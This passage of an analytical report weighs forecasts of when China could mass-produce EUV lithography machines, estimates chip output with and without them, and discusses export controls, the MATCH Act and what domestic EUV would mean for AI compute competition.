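The UBS team, led by Francois-Xavier Bouvignies, judged Chinese patents on light sources and lasers to be about as mature as ASML's technology in 2004, some 15 years before ASML's machines entered mass production. The same lag from 2026 would put Chinese mass production at about 2041, close to the base-rate estimate. UBS makes only the weaker claim that China is unlikely to have a viable EUV tool within a decade. The Next Web's headline changes this to "this decade", which would cover the next few years rather than the period to 2036.

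Patents are a useful second source because they don't depend on anonymous accounts of one machine. But UBS's comparison doesn't cover the mirrors or the integration of the whole scanner, and the people running a secret project may choose not to patent their best work. The patent-based forecast also agrees with the base rate partly because both assume that China will follow ASML's timetable from its estimated starting point.

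Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University, makes a similar forecast based on his technical experience. New Kerala quotes him as saying that a one-off demonstration of a Chinese EUV system is possible, but that a system for high-volume manufacturing is unlikely within ten years.

In 2024, ASML's chief executive said China was 10 to 15 years behind, according to Shilov's *ASML CEO says China is 10 to 15 years behind*. A gap of that size implies that China would start 5 nm production with EUV between 2030 and 2035, 10 to 15 years after TSMC did. Adding the gap to the date of the statement gives 2034 to 2039 instead. The remark was about chipmaking in general, so neither range is a forecast of when China will field EUV machines.

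Sales figures give the sceptics some support. A July 2025 CSET study found that between 2019 and 2024 Chinese firms gained eight percentage points of the world market in wafer-polishing tools and six points each in etching and deposition, but almost nothing in lithography. Their largest share in any type of lithography machine was 4 percent, in i-line machines, an old type that prints with 365 nm light. CSET warns, however, that market share lags behind innovation, and its data leave out tools that a conglomerate builds for its own use, so they would not include an EUV machine built for Huawei's fabs.

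The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington has published two items on China's EUV effort, but neither gives a date for when China will field production machines. In *Breakthroughs or Boasts*, the research interns Jacob Wentz and Anita Lin call EUV "firmly out of reach" for China and argue that local governments and firms exaggerate their progress to win funding from Beijing. Chris McGuire, the guest in *China's EUV Manhattan Project and Export Control Mythbusting with Chris McGuire*, works at another think tank, the Council on Foreign Relations. Neither item is a forecast by Gregory Allen, a senior adviser at CSIS who used to direct its AI centre.

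### The crowds and the expert panel

Metaculus has the earliest date, but for an undemanding event. In August 2025 the median forecast for domestic EUV equipment was November 2027, with the middle half of the estimates running from September 2025 to October 2030. By June 2026 the median had moved to 12 May 2027. The question is about a "fully functional EUV lithography machine", and the AI Futures Project notes that a single prototype might satisfy it. If so, 2027 is roughly in line with ASML's history, because ASML took two years to get from its first demonstration tools to working chips. It is still earlier than people close to the Shenzhen project expect.

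Another Metaculus question, on volume production with EUV before 2033, stood at 87 percent in June 2026, down from 90 percent the previous year. Its title doesn't require a Chinese-made machine, so a Chinese fab could meet the condition with an ASML machine if the US and Dutch governments relaxed their export controls. A related question by DerMannOhneEigenschaften (2023), *Will a Chinese firm market an EUV photolithography machine before 2033*, does require a Chinese maker, but a firm can market a machine long before a customer can run it profitably. The probability on that question rose from 80 to 90 percent over the same period.

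RAND's wording avoids most of these problems, though it allows foreign parts. The machines must come from an organisation based in China and process at least 90 wafers an hour, and machines used only for research or demonstration don't count. If output scales with source power as it did for ASML, 90 wafers an hour would require about 180 watts, twelve times the minimum power stated for Langdao's prototype source. When the question closed at the end of November 2024, the crowd gave a 45 percent chance that China would meet these criteria before 2030.

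Forecasters have been unable to update that number because RAND has closed the platform, and the RAND Forecasting Initiative is now a read-only archive. The forecast therefore predates the news of the Shenzhen prototype, which might have raised it, and the insiders' view that even test chips may not come until 2030, which should have lowered it.

Ying Yi Dang, a technology fellow at RAND, told the RAND Forecasting Initiative that Dang had helped write the question so that researchers could compare the crowd with RAND's analysts. In a companion question, *Will a Chinese organization produce DUV (ArFi) photolithography machines* (2024), the Initiative asked whether a Chinese organization would produce immersion DUV machines before 2026 that could process 140 wafers an hour. The crowd put the probability at 37 percent.

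RAND's *How to Forecast China's Lithography Leap* (May 2026) compared the crowd's forecasts with those from a workshop of experts using the Delphi method, in which panellists give estimates, see the group's reasoning and then revise. According to ThinkTankWeekly's summary (2026), which has the same title, both groups identified similar influences on China's progress, and the experts were slightly more accurate. The experts stressed how little time China had for such a leap.

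Only the DUV deadline had passed by then, so the experts' lead rests on at most one outcome. No Chinese machine is known to have met the condition before 2026, and the report of mass production came seven months too late. The experts presumably gave a probability below 37 percent. A small advantage on one question is almost no evidence about which group will be more accurate about EUV in 2030.

The forecasts still disagree about speed after accounting for differences in wording. ASML needed 9 to 11 years to get from its demonstration tools to a machine rated at 125 wafers an hour. To field a production tool before 2030, China would have about five years from its prototype, so RAND's crowd gave nearly even odds to a pace roughly twice ASML's. Volume production on Chinese machines before 2033 would require China to go at least 1.5 times as fast as ASML did. The 87 percent forecast implies that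 this is close to certain, unless many of the forecasters were counting on imported machines. UBS and the AI Futures Project start from ASML's pace. China might go faster, given its money and its knowledge of what works, but the Shenzhen project's slow route to a first working chip is a reason to doubt that China will beat ASML's pace by as much as the crowds expect.

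## What domestic EUV machines would mean for AI compute controls and competition

The usual argument for keeping EUV machines out of China has four steps:

1. Frontier AI needs large amounts of compute, or processing power.
2. Compute on that scale needs advanced chips in large numbers.
3. Making those chips in large numbers needs EUV.
4. Denying China EUV therefore keeps it behind in AI.

AI developers use compute to train models, run experiments and answer users. A lab that is short of compute can partly compensate by using more efficient algorithms or training its models on the outputs of stronger ones, so a lab with a tenth of the compute isn't ten times as far behind. But labs with more compute can use efficient algorithms too.

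The need for advanced chips is less strict. Many weaker chips wired together can do the same total computation as fewer advanced ones, but they need more electricity, networking and engineering.

Chinese AI firms can also use chips made outside China. The US government allows sales of Nvidia's H200 processor to China case by case, although Nvidia has stopped selling the chip under these licences, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). Chinese firms also use advanced chips remotely in overseas data centres, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang acknowledged to senators in December 2026 that smugglers bring computers with Nvidia chips into China. Denying China EUV machines limits the chips it can make, but keeps it behind only if other controls limit the chips Chinese firms can buy, rent or smuggle.

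### What China makes without EUV

SMIC was selling 7 nm chips by 2022 without any EUV machines. *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), by Ryan Fedasiuk and Julia Torres of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, estimates how many such chips China could print with the immersion DUV machines it has bought from ASML. Chinese customers bought close to 90 of these machines in 2024, about 70 percent of ASML's immersion sales. Each machine could in theory make 2.4 million passes over a wafer in a year. A 7 nm chip needs more than 80 lithography steps, and about a dozen of them require exposing the wafer two to four times.

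If immersion machines did all of this work and never stopped, 90 of them would finish about two million wafers a year. Downtime would lower that figure, but using simpler machines for the coarser steps, as fabs do, would raise it. AEI puts the total at several million wafers and concludes that China's whole fleet of several hundred machines will almost certainly be able to print the 1.6 million dies that Huawei wants for its AI accelerators in 2026. A die is a piece of silicon cut from a wafer, and one accelerator can contain several.

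At 30 working dies per wafer, 1.6 million dies take only about 53,000 wafers, less than 3 percent of two million, so the number of scanners in the country can't be the main limit on Huawei's output. Most of the scanners presumably print memory and older kinds of chips, and some may have been idle. *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, a CSIS study by Gregory Allen, reports that ASML's chief executive told investors in July 2024 that Chinese chipmakers were struggling to "digest" the equipment they had bought.

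Yield, the share of dies that work, is a tighter limit. AEI cites estimates that SMIC's 5 nm process costs 40 to 50 percent more than TSMC's, with yields as low as 20 percent. It puts China's current production at 1 to 2 percent of the capacity of the US-led chip ecosystem, which presumably includes TSMC's fabs in Taiwan. Huawei reportedly shipped 800,000 AI accelerators in 2025, but most of them used stockpiled silicon from TSMC, so that number is a poor measure of Chinese production.

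China's own immersion machines, which reportedly went into mass production in 2026, add little so far. Even if the 20 or so planned for 2027 were as good as ASML's, which nobody has shown, they would amount to less than a quarter of what China bought from ASML in 2024. Their main value is that they could keep some fabs running if ASML had to stop selling and servicing machines in China.

China can make advanced chips without EUV, but the penalty for doing so grows with each node, and TSMC is already producing chips at 2 nm.

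### How much one machine would add

A rough formula gives the number of working dies that one EUV machine can supply in a year:

$$\text{dies per year} = \frac{\text{wafers per hour} \times 8{,}760 \times \text{running time}}{\text{EUV layers per chip}} \times \text{good dies per wafer}$$

A hypothetical machine that processes 100 wafers an hour and runs 70 percent of the time would finish about 30,700 wafers a year if each chip had 20 EUV layers. At 30 good dies per wafer, it would supply about 920,000 dies a year. No public figures exist for a Chinese machine, but numbers from ASML, SMIC and Langdao, the Shanghai start-up with the 15-watt light source, give an idea of the range.

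| Case | Wafers per hour | Good dies per wafer | Dies per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illustration | 100 | 30 | 920,000 |
| A tenth of that throughput | 10 | 30 | 92,000 |
| ASML's NXE:3400B of 2017, at its rated speed | 125 | 30 | 1.15 million |
| ASML's current machines | 220 | 30 | 2.0 million |
| The lowest yield cited for SMIC's 5 nm process | 100 | 13 | 400,000 |
| A source of Langdao's stated minimum power, at that yield | 7.5 | 13 | 30,000 |

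The yield cases assume large dies of 800 square millimetres, close to the biggest a scanner can print. About 65 fit on a wafer, so 30 good dies is a yield of just under half, and a 20 percent yield gives 13. SMIC's yield is for a multipatterning process. A mature EUV process should do better because it has fewer steps, but a new process on an unproven machine might not.

One machine like the one in the illustration would supply more than half of Huawei's 2026 target of 1.6 million dies. If that target represents 1 to 2 percent of the US-led industry's output, matching the industry would take 80 to 160 million dies, or roughly 90 to 170 such machines. At a tenth of the throughput, it would take 900 to 1,700 machines.

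This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, because it treats all dies as equal and applies AEI's percentage for current capacity to a target for the whole year. But it is consistent with the AI Futures Project's point that China would have to catch up with the hundreds of EUV machines ASML has already shipped. ASML also keeps improving its machines, so the number China needs will rise while it builds them. Each machine would need its own matched set of mirrors, and nobody in China is known to have produced such a set.

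A factory with EUV machines also needs older DUV machines. If making a chip takes 80 lithography steps and 20 use EUV, DUV machines would do the other 60. For 30,700 wafers a year, that comes to about 1.8 million passes, a full year's work for one of ASML's immersion machines. A Chinese EUV line would therefore still depend on DUV machines that ASML now maintains, unless domestic ones were good enough by then.

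An AI accelerator needs more than working dies, and AEI identifies memory and packaging as two further bottlenecks. Accelerators use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips mounted beside the processor that feed it data fast enough to keep it busy. EUV machines don't stack memory or join it to the processor, so if China can make HBM for only half a million accelerators, making a second million processors wouldn't give it any more accelerators. Masks and resists could also limit production. As the AI Futures Project points out, Chinese EUV machines that depended on Japanese resist would still be vulnerable to export controls.

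### Whether controls slow China down or speed it up

Paul Triolo argues in American Affairs that export controls have sped up Chinese toolmaking. This is plausible because controls give Chinese fabs a reason to work with domestic toolmakers. According to the AI Futures Project, Chinese makers of etching, deposition and cleaning tools have had unusually high sales as fabs switched to them in response to controls.

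In October 2026, ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, made the related argument that limits on sales would only push Chinese rivals to build their own tools faster (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). ASML earned nearly a third of its 2025 revenue in China, so it has a clear interest in this conclusion, though the conclusion could still be right.

In a CSIS study, Allen disputes that there is any simple relationship between export controls and China's technological progress. China made its greatest progress in sectors without export controls, such as solar cells and electric cars, where foreign companies or open trade helped Chinese suppliers grow. By late 2024 Tesla's Shanghai factory was buying more than 95 percent of its parts locally, and those suppliers now serve Tesla's Chinese competitors. In chipmaking, foreign equipment firms used to help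 Chinese fabs plan their facilities, fix problems and sometimes develop advanced processes. The controls of October 2022 ended much of that help for advanced chips.

However, comparisons between sectors are weak evidence of what controls do, because governments tend to control the technologies that are hardest to copy. China's slow progress in lithography might be due entirely to the technology's difficulty. Allen similarly attributes the difference between solar and chip equipment mainly to complexity.

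The timing of China's efforts is more informative. Beijing set its 2030 target for domestic EUV in 2015, years before the modern controls, in a roadmap that also called for domestic immersion DUV machines before 2025. Research spending at China's eight largest listed equipment companies grew very quickly both before and after controls began, though somewhat more slowly since 2021. Allen suggests that the controls of 2018 to 2020 made China more determined without cutting off foreign help, and that its determination was already close to its maximum by the time the controls of 2022 and 2023 cut off much of that help. He acknowledges that the slowdown could instead have happened because Chinese fabs spent their money on stockpiling foreign machines. The data also exclude Huawei's equipment subsidiaries, which may well account for much of the EUV spending.

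One of Allen's cases partly supports Triolo. In 2019 the memory maker YMTC launched a campaign to remove American technology from its supply chain. More than 800 people at the company and its suppliers worked on it. No significant US controls applied to YMTC at the time, so fear of future controls was enough to prompt the campaign. But the case also implies that relaxing controls now would do little to slow China's toolmakers, because the fear of future controls would remain.

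Both sides could be right about EUV, because controls can speed up China's first domestic machine and still reduce China's compute for many years. Suppose, with invented dates, that without controls China would have bought EUV machines from 2019 and built its own by 2045, and that controls lead it to build them by 2039. The controls would then keep China without EUV for twenty years, but end its dependence on ASML six years earlier. Whether that is a good trade depends on which years matter most for AI.

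The trade-off is less favourable for immersion DUV. China already has a large fleet of these machines and its own are in early production, so a new ban would take away less capacity and give Chinese toolmakers a ready market.

### Parts, servicing and the MATCH Act

A ban on selling complete EUV machines doesn't stop China from assembling its own from foreign parts, as the Shenzhen team reportedly did. AEI recommends that Congress deal with complete machines first and parts later, because building a machine from parts is much harder than buying one. That order makes sense for DUV machines, which ASML still sells to China. For EUV, parts should come first, because sales of complete machines are already banned and the remaining gaps are parts and people. ASML's contracts forbid its core suppliers to provide EUV components to other firms, but they don't cover second-hand parts already in China.

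Controls on durable parts stop working once China has stockpiled enough of them or learned to make them. Controls on resists and servicing work for longer, because a fab needs both for as long as it runs. AEI says immersion machines need specialised maintenance about every six months, and ASML's own staff often do it on site. Cutting off that maintenance would reduce China's output of AI chips within a year or two, long before any Chinese-made EUV machine could add to it. The cutoff would also force Chinese engineers to learn to maintain the machines themselves, which is useful experience for people trying to build one.

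The main bill on these questions is the MATCH Act, which members of both parties introduced in Congress in April 2026. By then, the US government had not substantively updated its controls on chips and chipmaking equipment since December 2024, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*. The bill would give allies such as the Netherlands and Japan 150 days to match American restrictions on selling and servicing chipmaking tools in China. If they didn't, the Commerce Department would have to apply US rules to their companies' equipment. The department has some ability to do this because ASML's machines contain American technology, including light sources from its Californian subsidiary Cymer.

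Congress has weakened the bill since then. A March 2026 draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *MATCH Act* (2026), would have required licences to service tools at the listed Chinese facilities, with a policy of refusing them. A later version, described in *US Bill Targeting Chinese Chipmaking Scaled Back Under Pressure*, would still require licences but drops the policy of refusal. It would also ban foreign firms from selling to SMIC and the memory makers CXMT and YMTC for plants where Washington already forbids American tools. The effect on servicing would depend on how many licences the Commerce Department grants.

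In July 2026 the MATCH Act and two bills on AI chips were due to join the Senate's version of the annual defence bill, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Banks's office. One of the chip bills, the AI Overwatch Act, would block sales to China of chips in Nvidia's Blackwell class for at least 18 months. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for the measures for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), which cites Politico. Faisal writes that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the sponsors needed. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than 50 years, so the measures have a good chance, but as of early December they are not law. A similar chip measure dropped out of the previous year's bill after Nvidia lobbied against it.

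Stanciuc reports that the Dutch foreign ministry objects to the bill's reach and calls extraterritorial measures "unacceptable between partners". The controls need Dutch cooperation to work well. AEI says the Netherlands didn't extend its controls to some advanced DUV and inspection tools until September 2024, which gave Chinese firms two years to stockpile. Another 150 days of warning could lead them to stockpile more.

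### Which arrives first, the machines or very capable AI

Forecasts based on ASML's history put large-scale Chinese EUV production in the late 2030s or early 2040s. Whether that is too late to affect competition in AI depends on how fast AI advances.

If developers build AI that can do most research and engineering by the early 2030s, they would mostly use chips made in the late 2020s and just after. China's share of that compute would depend on imports, smuggling, rented data centres, multipatterning and memory. On this timeline, controls on chips, HBM and DUV servicing would matter much more than the mirrors from Changchun. Domestic EUV would come too late to decide who built such a system first, but it would still matter afterwards because compute also limits how many copies a country can run.

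If progress is slower and compute is still a main constraint around 2040, domestic EUV could change the balance. But at 30 machines a year, in line with ASML's early sales, China would still need three to six years to build the 90 to 170 machines estimated above, a figure based on the gap in 2026.

AI could also bring the machines forward. The AI Futures Project notes that EUV machines run on millions of lines of code, which coding agents can already help to write. Better simulations could replace some physical experiments, and automated laboratories could run the rest faster. But much of the work would still consist of trying out materials and processes on real equipment. If *p* is the share of the remaining work that AI can't speed up, and AI makes everything else *k* times as fast, the remaining time shrinks from *T* to

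$$T' = T \times \left(p + \frac{1-p}{k}\right)$$

If China matched ASML's pace from its 2006 demonstration tools, production would begin in 2039, 13 years from now. If AI made half of the work five times as fast but couldn't speed up the rest, the wait would fall to 7.8 years and production would begin around 2034. Even infinitely fast AI would save only half the time, which would move the start of production to 2033. These inputs are guesses, and the most important is *p*, the share of the work that AI can't speed up. Robots that ran experiments around the clock would reduce *p*, while a long wait for reliability data from working fabs would keep it high.

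A large speed-up of this kind requires AI that is already very capable, so it would come too late to help China build such AI first. ASML and its suppliers could use the same AI to improve their own machines, and they might gain more from it because they have data from hundreds of scanners in use.
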